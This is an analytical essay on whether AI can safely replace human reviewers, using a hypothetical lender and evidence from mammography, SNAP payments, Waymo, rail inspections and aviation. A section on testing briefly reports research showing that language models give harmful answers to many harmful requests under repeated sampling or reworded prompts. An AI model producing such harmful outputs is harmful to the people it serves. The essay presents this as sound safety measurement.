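MASAI is good evidence that an AI and one radiologist can replace two radiologists in most cases. However, it used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, all in one country. It also did not test removing the last radiologist, and Gommers says the trial doesn't support replacing people with AI. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI found about 98% as many cancers as standard reading, close enough to meet the trial's standard for being no worse. That figure counts cancers found at screening, which is a weaker test than counting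 interval cancers.

The risk scores were worse at finding the cancers that radiologists miss than the ones they catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the program used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share stayed at about 45%.

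### Full review, random samples and the riskiest cases

The invented firm could review every case, a random sample, or the cases that its AI system ranks as riskiest. Suppose that the riskiest 5% of cases contain 60% of the AI's severe errors, and that reviewers catch half of the severe errors in the cases they see. Reviewing these 50,000 cases at $5 each costs $0.25m a year and avoids $1.5m of the $5m expected loss (half of 60%).

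| Cases reviewed | Cost of review | Expected loss avoided | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $5.5m |
| Random 5% | $0.25m | $0.125m | $5.625m |
| Riskiest 5% | $0.25m | $1.5m | $4.25m |
| All | $5m | $2.5m | $8m |

Having people review every AI decision is the most expensive option, and costs more than the $7m the firm would pay if people made all the decisions without AI. It also lets through more severe errors, one in 8 million decisions compared with one in 10 million for people alone. That could happen in practice if automation bias makes people worse at checking a decision than at making it.

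Reviewing an average case would break even only if reviewers caught every severe error. Since they catch half, review saves more than it costs only when a case is more than twice as risky as average. The riskiest 5% of cases are twelve times as risky as average, so each $5 review of those cases saves $30 on average.

The reviews would still pay for themselves with much worse reviewers or a much worse ranking. If reviewers caught only 27% of severe errors, as players did with the rarest items in the baggage game, they would still avoid $0.81m. The reviews would break even at a catch rate of about 8%. The ranking is at least as doubtful. The mammography program gave its top score to about a tenth of the examinations in MASAI, and that score covered less than half of the interval cancers in the later comparison. If the invented firm's riskiest 5% contained 30% of severe errors instead of 60%,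 the reviews would avoid $0.75m.

A severe error would still reach the reviewers only about once in seven years, and they would catch one about once in 13 years. A manager who saw them go ten years without catching one might well close the team, even though it saves money on average.

A random sample of 50,000 cases would contain a severe error about once in 80 years, so random sampling would almost never catch one. It can still measure ordinary mistakes, including those in cases the AI ranks as safe. If reviewers find as many mistakes in those cases as in the risky ones, the ranking isn't working, at least for ordinary mistakes. So a small random sample is probably worth its cost alongside the risk-based reviews.

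### Telling reviewers where to look

A reviewer who uses a ranking to choose which file to open still has to find the error in it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates what happens when an AI also points to the suspected error. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments total 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits, and some could owe more than a billion dollars a year.

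The simulation used federal records of payment errors to compare three ways of checking cases before the money goes out:

- In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of an error, and reviewers search chosen parts of the riskiest files, such as income.
- In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific problems, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.
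- In combined review, people check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the riskiest cases without flags.

Twenty-seven states (counting the District of Columbia as one) started at or above 6%. Combined review brought 26 of them below 6%, risk-based review 25, and AI-based review 19. In states where both combined and risk-based review reached the target, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

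Much of that gap comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. If an ordinary search also succeeded 80% of the time, risk-based review would cost only 2.8 times as much. But risk-based review was still three times as expensive as combined review even when the ranking put every case with an error at the top, so knowing where to look within a file helps beyond knowing which files to check.

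Flags also miss some errors. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the file may contain no trace of it for an AI to find. In Massachusetts, reviewers checked every flag and the error rate still had not fallen below 6%. Combined review also did not search the other parts of flagged cases, which was one reason the District of Columbia missed the target. A variant that did search them brought all 27 below 6%, but it usually cost more.

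The simulation does not measure the AI's accuracy but assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are real. The second figure is unrealistic for severe errors because they are so rare. If an AI flagged 80% of the invented firm's severe errors and wrongly flagged only one good case in a thousand, reviewers would get about 1,000 false flags a year and one real flag every five years. Checking the flags would cost only about $5,000 a year, but reviewers might get used to dismissing them, much as Knight Capital's staff did not generally read the emails that could have warned them.

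### Losing the skill to check

So far, the share of errors that reviewers catch has stayed the same from year to year. Gan and Gan model how that share changes when people stop practising. In their model, an organisation uses both an automated checker and human experts to detect errors. The experts' skill fades without practice or training, which both cost money. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it. When the checker fails, the experts have to detect errors with whatever skill they have left.

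| Share of errors detected | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Five periods later | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

These numbers illustrate the model and don't come from a real organisation. The managers in the model aren't careless. Their organisation bears all the harm from its errors and they expect skill to fade, but they let routine practice stop because that is cheaper on average. Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the stronger checker and 15.0% with the weaker one. With a checker of middling quality, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less skill. When the checker first fails, it detects 23% of errors, compared with 50% for an organisation that bears all the harm.

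Retraining takes time to work, and skill keeps fading in the meantime. Gan and Gan give an example in which 10% of skill disappears each period and new training first helps after four periods. To have enough skill throughout, the organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs.

The closest real-world evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI to help find them, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

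Fading skill makes automation expensive to reverse, and firms do sometimes reverse it, as Ford did when it returned to experienced engineers. The invented firm's human baseline of one severe error in 10 million decisions assumes reviewers who decide cases all day. If out-of-practice reviewers made three times as many severe errors, the expected loss would be $6m a year, more than the $5m under the AI. Adding the $5m cost of the reviews, the firm would pay $11m a year until the reviewers regained their skill, compared with $7m before it automated.

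During such a period, the firm could stop more cases on weak evidence. In Gan and Gan's model, if the organisation with the stronger checker accepts false alarms on 20% of good cases instead of 5%, it detects 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%. For a lender, this would mean delaying many good loans.

A firm can also pay to keep its reviewers in practice. Reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and those who don't must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. In the model, keeping reviewers skilled enough to detect half of all errors without the checker raises costs by about 15% with the strongest checker and doesn't raise them with the weaker ones.

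The hypothetical firm's risk-based reviews would give only a few people some practice. At five minutes each, 50,000 reviews would keep two or three people busy full time, while deciding all one million cases by hand would take more than 40 people.

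## Estimating how often severe errors occur

The invented firm's rate of one severe error in 4 million AI decisions is an assumption, but a real firm would have to estimate its rate. It could run a pilot in which the AI works through real cases for a few months while people still make the final decisions. This works well for measuring ordinary mistakes, but even a perfect pilot gives very little information about severe errors.

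### The rule of three

Suppose the AI makes a severe error with probability p on each decision, and an error on one case doesn't affect the next. The chance of n decisions in a row without a severe error is then (1 − p)^n. A long clean run is unlikely if p is high, so it puts a limit on p. The usual limit is the value at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

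p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After n clean cases, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

If the firm's pilot covers 300,000 decisions and finds no severe error, the upper limit on the severe error rate is 1 in 100,000. At a million approvals a year, that rate would mean ten severe errors and a loss of $200m, 40 times the $5m in the example. The $200m assumes the highest rate consistent with the pilot's results, so it is not a forecast.

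| Decisions without a severe error | Highest rate not ruled out, in severe errors per year | Yearly loss at that rate | Chance that an AI with a true rate of 1 in 4 million gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 10 | $200m | 93% |
| 3 million | 1 | $20m | 47% |
| 9.2 million | 0.325 | $6.5m | 10% |
| 12 million | 0.25 | $5m | 5% |
| 30 million | 0.1 | $2m | Below 0.1% |

The firm would need 9.2 million decisions without a severe error to rule out any rate above its break-even point of 1 in 3.1 million, which would take more than nine years. Ruling out rates above 1 in 4 million would take 12 years, and ruling out rates above the human rate of 1 in 10 million would take 30. Paying for both people and AI costs $5m a year more than using the AI alone, so a 12-year pilot would cost an extra $60m.

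The AI would probably fail such a test anyway. An AI with the error rate assumed in the example makes an average of three severe errors in 12 million decisions and has only a 5% chance of making none. Only a much safer system would be likely to pass.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

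Measuring a rate takes more data than putting a limit on it. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, so the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. By the same formula, the invented firm would have to wait for 96 severe errors, which would take 384 years and cost $1.9bn.

Even with a lower standard of proof, the firm's pilot couldn't rule out large losses. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the 3 in the rule becomes 0.7, and the upper limit from the pilot would still be 2.3 severe errors a year, or $46m. The rule also assumes that the firm notices every severe error during the pilot, but a bad loan may default only after the pilot has ended.

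One objection is that firms rarely start from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, points out that nobody would develop a driverless car without precautions that justify some confidence in it before it goes on the road. It is more realistic to ask how much driving it adds to that confidence. This is fair, but it helps the invented firm less than one might hope.

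Suppose the firm thinks its AI is equally likely to have the error rate in the example or ten times that rate, one in 400,000. The chance of completing the pilot without a severe error is 93% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher rate. After a clean pilot, the firm should put the chance that its AI has the lower rate at about two in three. Its expected loss is still about $20m a year, mostly because of the one-in-three chance that the AI has the higher rate.

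Automation pays on average only if the firm is about 97% sure that it has the better AI. To be that sure, the firm would need to see about 1.5 million decisions without a severe error. That is far fewer than 12 million, but only because the firm has assumed that its AI can't make severe errors more often than once in 400,000 decisions.

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

A test can give more information if it records how close the AI came to failing on each case. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester can estimate the probability of a bad answer even when the first answer was fine.

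Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to forecast failures that had not appeared in testing, such as a model giving out dangerous chemical information. They took the ten highest probabilities in a test and extended the pattern to larger numbers of questions. If p_n is the probability of failure on the riskiest of n questions, the pattern is

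−log(p_n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the test results determine. Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks the logarithm by the same proportion.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 test cases goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 goes wrong once in 1,000. The power of ten has fallen by a quarter, from four to three. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in cases, the riskiest of a million cases will go wrong about once in 18 attempts. A small change in the test results would change this forecast a lot. If the riskiest of the 1,000 cases had gone wrong once in 2,000 attempts, the forecast for a million cases would be about once in 70.

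Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They also forecast the share of questions that would have a high chance of triggering a bad answer, and were off by a factor of about six or seven on average. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the results instead of only the highest ones, was off by a factor of 2,000 or more, so typical results are evidently a poor guide to extreme ones.

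A factor of six is impressive for events that nobody has seen, but too imprecise for the invented firm, because its AI stops saving money if the true rate is 1.3 times the assumed one. The method could warn the firm against a terrible AI but couldn't settle a close decision.

It also assumes that the test cases and the later cases come from the same population. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the two differ, and they note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt to it. A lender would face this problem with fraudsters. The lender would also need to know the right answer to every test case. If a forged payslip fools the AI every time, running the file a thousand times produces a thousand approvals, and the lender will count them all as correct unless someone knows the payslip is forged.

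### Testing dangerous cases on purpose

A firm can also create dangerous cases to test the AI, rather than wait for them to occur. Suppose only large frauds can cost the invented firm $20m, one application in 10,000 is such a fraud, and the AI approves one in 400 of them. Multiplying these two rates gives the example's rate of 1 in 4 million.

The firm can test the second number directly with forged applications. By the rule of three, if the AI approves none of 1,200 forgeries, its approval rate for forgeries is below 1 in 400. Getting the same limit from ordinary cases would take 12 million of them. If each forgery costs $200 to make, the test costs $240,000. Repeating it every year with new forgeries would reduce the firm's expected net gain from $1.5m to $1.26m a year, which seems a good price for evidence that would otherwise take 12 years to collect.

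The firm has to know how common large frauds are, though. If they make up one application in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000, the true limit is five times higher. The test forgeries must also be as convincing as real ones and include every kind of fraud that matters. Fraudsters may use a trick that the testers haven't thought of, and adding more forgeries of familiar kinds won't reveal it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model misbehaves by sampling answers from an altered version that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. In their tests, this matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers without a failure from the original model would only have put the rate below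 1 in 167.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a deployer that rents its AI from a developer usually doesn't have. Angell and colleagues also used small open models and relied on another AI to recognise harmful answers. Their results still show how misleading it can be to test each request only once. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

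### Counting near misses

A *near miss* is an error that would have been severe if something had not stopped it, such as a fraudulent loan that the payments team blocks an hour before the money goes out. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a firm can measure their rate sooner. A firm that has 40 a year will know their frequency to within about a third after one year.

To estimate the rate of severe errors from near misses, the firm needs to know how many near misses occur for each severe error. In the example, a ratio of 160 to one would give 0.25 severe errors a year. But the firm can learn this ratio only from severe errors, which it rarely sees. It could use the ratio for its human reviewers instead. This assumes that an AI's mistakes become severe errors as often as theirs do.

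Driverless cars show that this assumption can fail. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a page of safety data from the largest US operator of driverless taxis, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The figures imply about 183 crashes with any injury, of which three caused a serious injury or a death. Human drivers covering the same distance on similar streets would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, 58 of them serious or fatal. Roughly one injury crash in 18 is therefore this severe for human drivers, compared with one in 61 for Waymo. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have given an estimate of about ten severe ones instead of three.

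Three crashes are too few to establish Waymo's ratio, though the error here would at least have overstated the danger. By contrast, a lender's AI could make fewer small mistakes than people do, but a larger share of its mistakes could be disastrous.

Somebody also has to catch near misses. Kalra and Paddock describe how trained drivers in test cars took over when a failure seemed imminent, and the developers then worked out what the car would have done by itself. A firm that removes its reviewers loses much of this evidence, and managers may take the near misses it still records as proof that the safeguards work.

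### When an estimate expires

An error rate applies only to the model, instructions and mix of cases it was measured on. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that past miles count fully as evidence only if nothing relevant changes, and that something relevant usually does change.

AI models change especially fast. Epoch AI's October 2026 test included Claude Fable 5.1, and its November test used Fable 5.2. A firm that needs 12 years of clean decisions from one model will never get them. Newer models are often better on average, but they don't necessarily make fewer severe errors.

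Small changes in wording can also affect the error rate. Angell and colleagues had an AI reword harmful requests without changing their meaning, and the chance of a harmful answer sometimes shifted by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from less than one in a million to 19%. The models should have refused these requests, so the error rate on loan files may be less sensitive to wording. Even so, a firm that edits its AI's instructions shouldn't assume that the old error rate still applies. Testing many wordings helps, since Angell and colleagues could use estimates for a sample of wordings to forecast the worst result among new ones fairly well.

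When the model changes, the invented firm could rerun its 300,000 pilot cases for $150,000 and have people review only the cases where the old and new models disagree. This would find many new mistakes on old kinds of cases. It wouldn't help when the cases change, for example because a recession brings in different borrowers or fraudsters discover what the AI lets through.

### Waymo had enough miles

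Waymo is one of the few companies with enough experience to compare its AI with people on serious outcomes. Human drivers on the streets where it operates have a crash that causes serious injury or death about once every 4.8 million miles, which is close to the hypothetical AI's rate of one severe error in 4 million decisions. But Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, whereas the firm takes four years to make 4 million decisions. Waymo also learns about crashes immediately.

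*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) described 6.1 million miles as too few to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes. At the human rate above, human drivers would be expected to have only 1.3 serious crashes over that distance. The data from Atlanta was also too limited in early 2026. Waymo had had no serious crashes there, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same record.

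Insurance claims are useful because they are more common than deaths and are recorded in roughly the same way for driverless and human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews the research on them. An initial study of Waymo covered 3.8 million miles, and a larger one covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. In the larger study, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% against newer cars with driver-assistance systems, a stricter benchmark.

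Crash reports are messier, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, had to remove hundreds of duplicate records before it could use them. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. The IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving driverless cars and supervised test cars were serious enough that an ordinary driver would have called the police.

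After this cleaning, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Injury crashes were down 81%, close to the 82% in Waymo's own, later data. This agreement matters because Waymo has an interest in the result. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more crashes than human drivers.

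The comparison has gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that during the study period Waymo did not operate driverless cars on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Its cars also often drive empty, which lowers the number of people they can injure regardless of how well they drive. The 271.3 million miles almost match the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure was for a fleet with no deaths at all. Human drivers at the US average would have had only about three fatalities over that distance, so the evidence is much stronger for serious injuries than for deaths.

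Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs. IIHS points out that even a minor impact can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors. Driverless cars could therefore cost more per crash even if they crash less often.

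Waymo's data are therefore good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers in the conditions where they drove, but they are not evidence about other companies' cars. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates.

### Track inspections and a substitute for derailments

Derailments on US railroads are too rare for a quick comparison of two ways to inspect track, so the regulator chose to measure something more common.

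Inspectors normally have to look at most main track twice a week. Railroads also have vehicles that automatically measure the track's *geometry*, such as the distance between the rails and whether one rail is higher than the other. In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked permission to cut visual inspections to twice a month where such vehicles run at least monthly. In December, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) allowed a smaller cut, to once a week, for five years.

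The permission depends on two limits:

- The track may have at most 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested. A defect counts if trains would have to slow by at least one speed class for the track to comply with the rules.
- It may have at most 0.1 defects per 100 miles that would require a drop of two or more classes.

If a group of lines exceeds either limit, inspectors must return to the normal schedule in the next inspection week. The railroads had asked to keep the reduced schedule unless they exceeded the limits for two months in a row, but the regulator thought this did too little to address the risk of derailment. The regulator also gave them 24 hours to protect trains from an ordinary defect, though they had asked for 72 hours to fix it, and required immediate protection from the worse kind.

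Geometry defects are common enough to count. On 1,000 miles of track, the first limit allows 20 defects in a monthly test, so a serious decline in maintenance would probably show up within a month or two. Detecting the same decline from derailments would take far longer.

The measurement covers only track geometry. An inspector on foot may see a loose bolt or a rotting tie that can leave the rails in position for now. If inspectors found fewer such faults because they came half as often, the defect count would not rise. If a fault appears at a random time and the next inspector to pass will spot it, it now goes unnoticed for 3.5 days on average, up from 1.75. The monthly measurements also don't have to cover crossovers or the diverging routes at switches.

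The unions raised much the same objection, arguing that automated systems can't identify some defects, that experienced inspectors are especially valuable at switches and other complicated track, and that the technology's record in earlier trials was questionable. The railroads' association replied that automated measurement finds defects earlier, that fewer visual inspections mean fewer injuries to inspectors, and that the ultimate test is preventing derailments. Railroads also cited a fall in geometry defects during the trials and said they could send inspectors to riskier places.

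The fall in defects is decent evidence that measuring track more often improves its geometry. It doesn't establish that railroads can safely halve their visual inspections, because several railroads never went below the required number during the trials. The Federal Railroad Administration accepts this reasoning. Under its new conditions, a railroad can't use its data to argue that reducing visual inspections is safe unless it actually reduces them.

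The regulator therefore allowed the change partly to find out whether it works. Each participating railroad must report its defects, inspections and any derailments every month, and the regulator has promised to publish the reports with its own analysis. It plans to decide after the first year whether to allow further cuts. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes the changes to other inspections as "only minor", although they allow railroads to halve those inspections.

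The most useful part of this arrangement for the invented firm is the automatic return to human inspection. The firm could set a limit on ordinary mistakes in its random samples and bring back full human review when the AI exceeds it. The railroads can bring back human inspection within a week because they still employ inspectors, but a firm that has dismissed its reviewers can't. The limit would also protect only against severe errors that become more common when ordinary mistakes do, just as the track geometry limits do little about a rotten tie.

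### One pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise phase of long flights while the other sleeps, with automation making up for the absent pilot. Airlines could then use fewer pilots on long-haul routes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned the Dutch and German national aerospace centres to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

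Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) had no accident record to study for *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, so they listed what the second pilot does and asked whether anything else could do it equally well. They drew on interviews, a large survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments. They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

One of the second pilot's jobs is to notice when the first becomes ill. The probability of sudden, complete incapacitation is around one in a million (presumably per hour of flight) among pilots aged 55 to 65. A simulation study suggested that the second pilot notices in about 90 seconds on average. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were less reliable, especially when the first pilot was only partly impaired. The second pilot can also ask whether the first feels all right.

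The second pilot also checks the first one's work, and Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace this check in every situation. Waking the sleeping pilot is only a partial solution, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment did not find that grogginess harmed the crew's performance after an interrupted rest, but it had few participants. The pilot flying alone also can't leave the seat for two hours or more, even to use the toilet.

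This conclusion is weaker than a finding that one pilot is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of some systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. The report also doesn't bind the agency. But where equal safety must be proven before the proposal can go ahead, missing evidence counts against it. The US rail regulator, by contrast, let railroads begin with incomplete evidence and collect more as they went.

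The invented firm could make a similar list before it runs any pilot. Its reviewers may do things that aren't in their job descriptions, such as phoning an employer when a payslip looks odd or remembering that the same address appeared on three applications last week. The AI may never do these things unless someone tells it to and gives it the means. The firm could use the list to help choose which forgeries to include among the 1,200, but not to work out whether the AI makes a severe error once in 4 million decisions or once in 400,000.

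## Very large losses and failures that strike many cases at once

A firm could know its rate of severe errors exactly and still not know how much money it needs to survive them. Suppose one AI system makes a $50,000 mistake a hundred times a year, and another makes a $200m mistake once every 40 years on average. Each has an expected loss of $5m a year. A firm can pay for the $50,000 mistakes out of revenue. For the $200m mistake, it needs $200m in a year that nobody can predict, and keeping that much money ready is expensive. Insurers have the same problem. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more variable losses require much larger reserves even if the expected loss is the same.

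### Heavy tails

So far, every severe error at the invented firm has cost exactly $20m. Real losses vary, and a distribution has a *heavy tail* if enormous losses are rare but still common enough to matter. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α

θ is the smallest possible loss, and α is the tail index. The lower α is, the heavier the tail. If α is above 1, the average loss is αθ/(α − 1).

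With θ = $10m and α = 2, the average loss is still $20m. But three quarters of errors now cost less than $20m, while one in 100 costs more than $100m and one in 10,000 costs more than $1bn. An average calculated from a short record of losses will usually be too low.

With α = 1, the average loss is infinite. Errors that cost between $10m and $100m add about $23m to the average. Errors between $100m and $1bn are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they add another $23m, and so does every further tenfold step. The average of the firm's actual losses therefore never settles, and typically rises by about $23m each time the number of recorded errors grows tenfold.

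Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that nobody can lose an infinite amount of money, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit real losses better and that capping them can give unstable or misleading results. In this example, the average loss per severe error is $56m with a cap of $1bn per error and $79m with a cap of $10bn. The invented firm breaks even at $30m per severe error, so automation would lose money on average with any cap above about $74m.

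Banks have good data on similar losses, called *operational losses*, which come from staff mistakes, fraud, failed processes and broken systems. Chen and Wang cite a 2004 analysis by Moscadelli, who estimated α for eight lines of banking business and got values between 0.7 and 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly so. Chen and Wang also cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for frauds detected at companies. For losses like these, the expected loss depends heavily on where the analyst puts the cap.

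A single firm can't easily find out how heavy its own tail is. Analysts often estimate α from the largest 1% to 5% of recorded losses, so a firm needs at least 1,000 recorded losses to have 50 for the estimate. The invented firm has one severe error every four years, so it would have to use other firms' data.

Very heavy tails can also stop risk sharing from protecting firms. Suppose two firms each suffer one loss with θ = $10m and α = 1, and agree to split the total equally. Alone, each would have a 5% chance of paying more than $200m. Under the agreement, each pays more than $200m if the total exceeds $400m. Both losses are at least $10m, so this happens whenever either one exceeds $390m. That has a 5.1% chance, so sharing makes a bill above $200m slightly more likely. Spreading losses normally lowers the amount a firm needs to hold, but Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected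 stochastic dominance*, show that it raises that amount for Pareto losses with an infinite average.

### Value at risk and the capital charge

*Value at risk* at the 99.5% level is the smallest sum that covers a firm's losses in at least 99.5% of years. *Expected shortfall* at that level is the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years. The *capital charge* is the yearly cost of holding money ready for losses far above the average.

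Suppose the invented firm wants to be able to pay for its severe errors in all but one year in 200, and that each error again costs $20m. If errors are independent and there are λ of them in an average year, the chance of exactly k in one year is

λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

λ is 0.1 for the human reviewers and 0.25 for the AI, which gives these chances:

| Severe errors in a year | Human reviewers | AI system |
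|---|---|---|
| None | 90.48% | 77.88% |
| At most one | 99.53% | 97.35% |
| At most two | 99.98% | 99.78% |

Under human review, the firm needs $20m of cover, enough for one error. With the AI, that amount is enough in only 97.35% of years, so the firm needs $40m.

The firm already counts the expected loss as a yearly cost, so it needs extra capital only for the rest. If capital costs 8% a year, the charges are

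- human reviewers: ($20m − $2m) × 8% = $1.44m
- AI system: ($40m − $5m) × 8% = $2.80m

The AI's charge is $1.36m higher, and the net gain from automation falls from $1.5m a year to $0.14m.

This gain is so small because value at risk moves in steps of $20m here, and the human reviewers are just below a step. If they made severe errors 4% more often, they too would need $40m of cover, and the gain from automating would rise to about $1.8m. Expected shortfall, which changes more smoothly, is about $39m for the human reviewers and $49m for the AI. A charge based on it leaves a gain of $0.95m.

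Heavy tails have the opposite effect. If the cost of each error follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2, value at risk is about $47m for human reviewers and $77m for the AI. Automation then loses more than half a million dollars a year, even though the expected losses are the same as before.

A real firm also has to estimate its losses in the worst year out of 200 without 200 years of records. Banks supplement their records with imagined scenarios. The Bank for International Settlements' *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* found that many banks had about twenty times as many scenarios above €10m as actual losses of that size. Their estimates of very large losses therefore rest mostly on judgment. Recent totals cannot replace these estimates, because they can fall while some failures become more severe. According to ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss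 Data Summary Report 2026*, which covers 79 banks, total operational losses fell to a five-year low in 2025 while the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

### Ten errors at once

The calculation has assumed that errors are unrelated, which is at least partly true of human reviewers. One may be tired and another may know little about payslips, so a forger who gets past one may fail with the next. But copies of one AI model have the same weaknesses. If a new kind of forged payslip fools the model, a gang can submit ten in a week and get ten loans. This is a *correlated failure*, in which one fault produces errors in many cases, or at many firms, at once.

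Suppose the AI still averages one severe error per 4 million decisions, but the errors come ten at a time, once in 40 years. The expected loss is still $5m a year (10 × $20m ÷ 40). The firm has no severe errors in about 97.5% of years, so to cover its losses in 99.5% of years it needs enough for one such event, or $200m. The capital charge is ($200m − $5m) × 8% = $15.6m.

| Per year | Human reviewers | AI, independent errors | AI, ten errors at once |
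|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $5.00m | $0.50m | $0.50m |
| Expected loss | $2.00m | $5.00m | $5.00m |
| Capital charge | $1.44m | $2.80m | $15.60m |
| Total | $8.44m | $8.30m | $21.10m |
| Gain from automating | | $0.14m | −$12.66m |

The firm now loses about $12.7m a year by automating. This result is much less sensitive to the assumptions than the $0.14m figure. Using expected shortfall reduces the loss only slightly, to $12.1m, and automation would still lose money if capital cost just 1% a year.

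Correlated errors are also harder to discover in advance, because the rule of three no longer holds. If severe errors come ten at a time, at the same average rate, the AI's chance of getting through 12 million decisions without one rises from 5% to 74%, so the more dangerous system would look safer in a pilot.

Value at risk can be zero even when a firm could suffer a very large loss. If the errors came 50 at a time, once in 200 years, the expected loss would still be $5m. But the firm would have no severe errors in slightly more than 99.5% of years, so its value at risk at that level would be zero, while its expected shortfall would be $1bn.

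### Why a common shock does not average out

Large firms and insurers normally rely on averages. With enough separate risks, the bad luck of some offsets the good luck of others. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows why this fails if everyone depends on the same model. Let q be the chance that a shared fault, such as a bad model update, strikes in a given period. Let m₀ be the average loss per firm in ordinary times and m₁ the average when the fault strikes. As the number of firms grows, the variance of their average loss approaches

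q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

With many firms, individual luck cancels out, so the average loss is m₁ with probability q and m₀ otherwise. The formula gives the variance of those two outcomes. This variance doesn't depend on the number of firms, so adding more can't bring it to zero.

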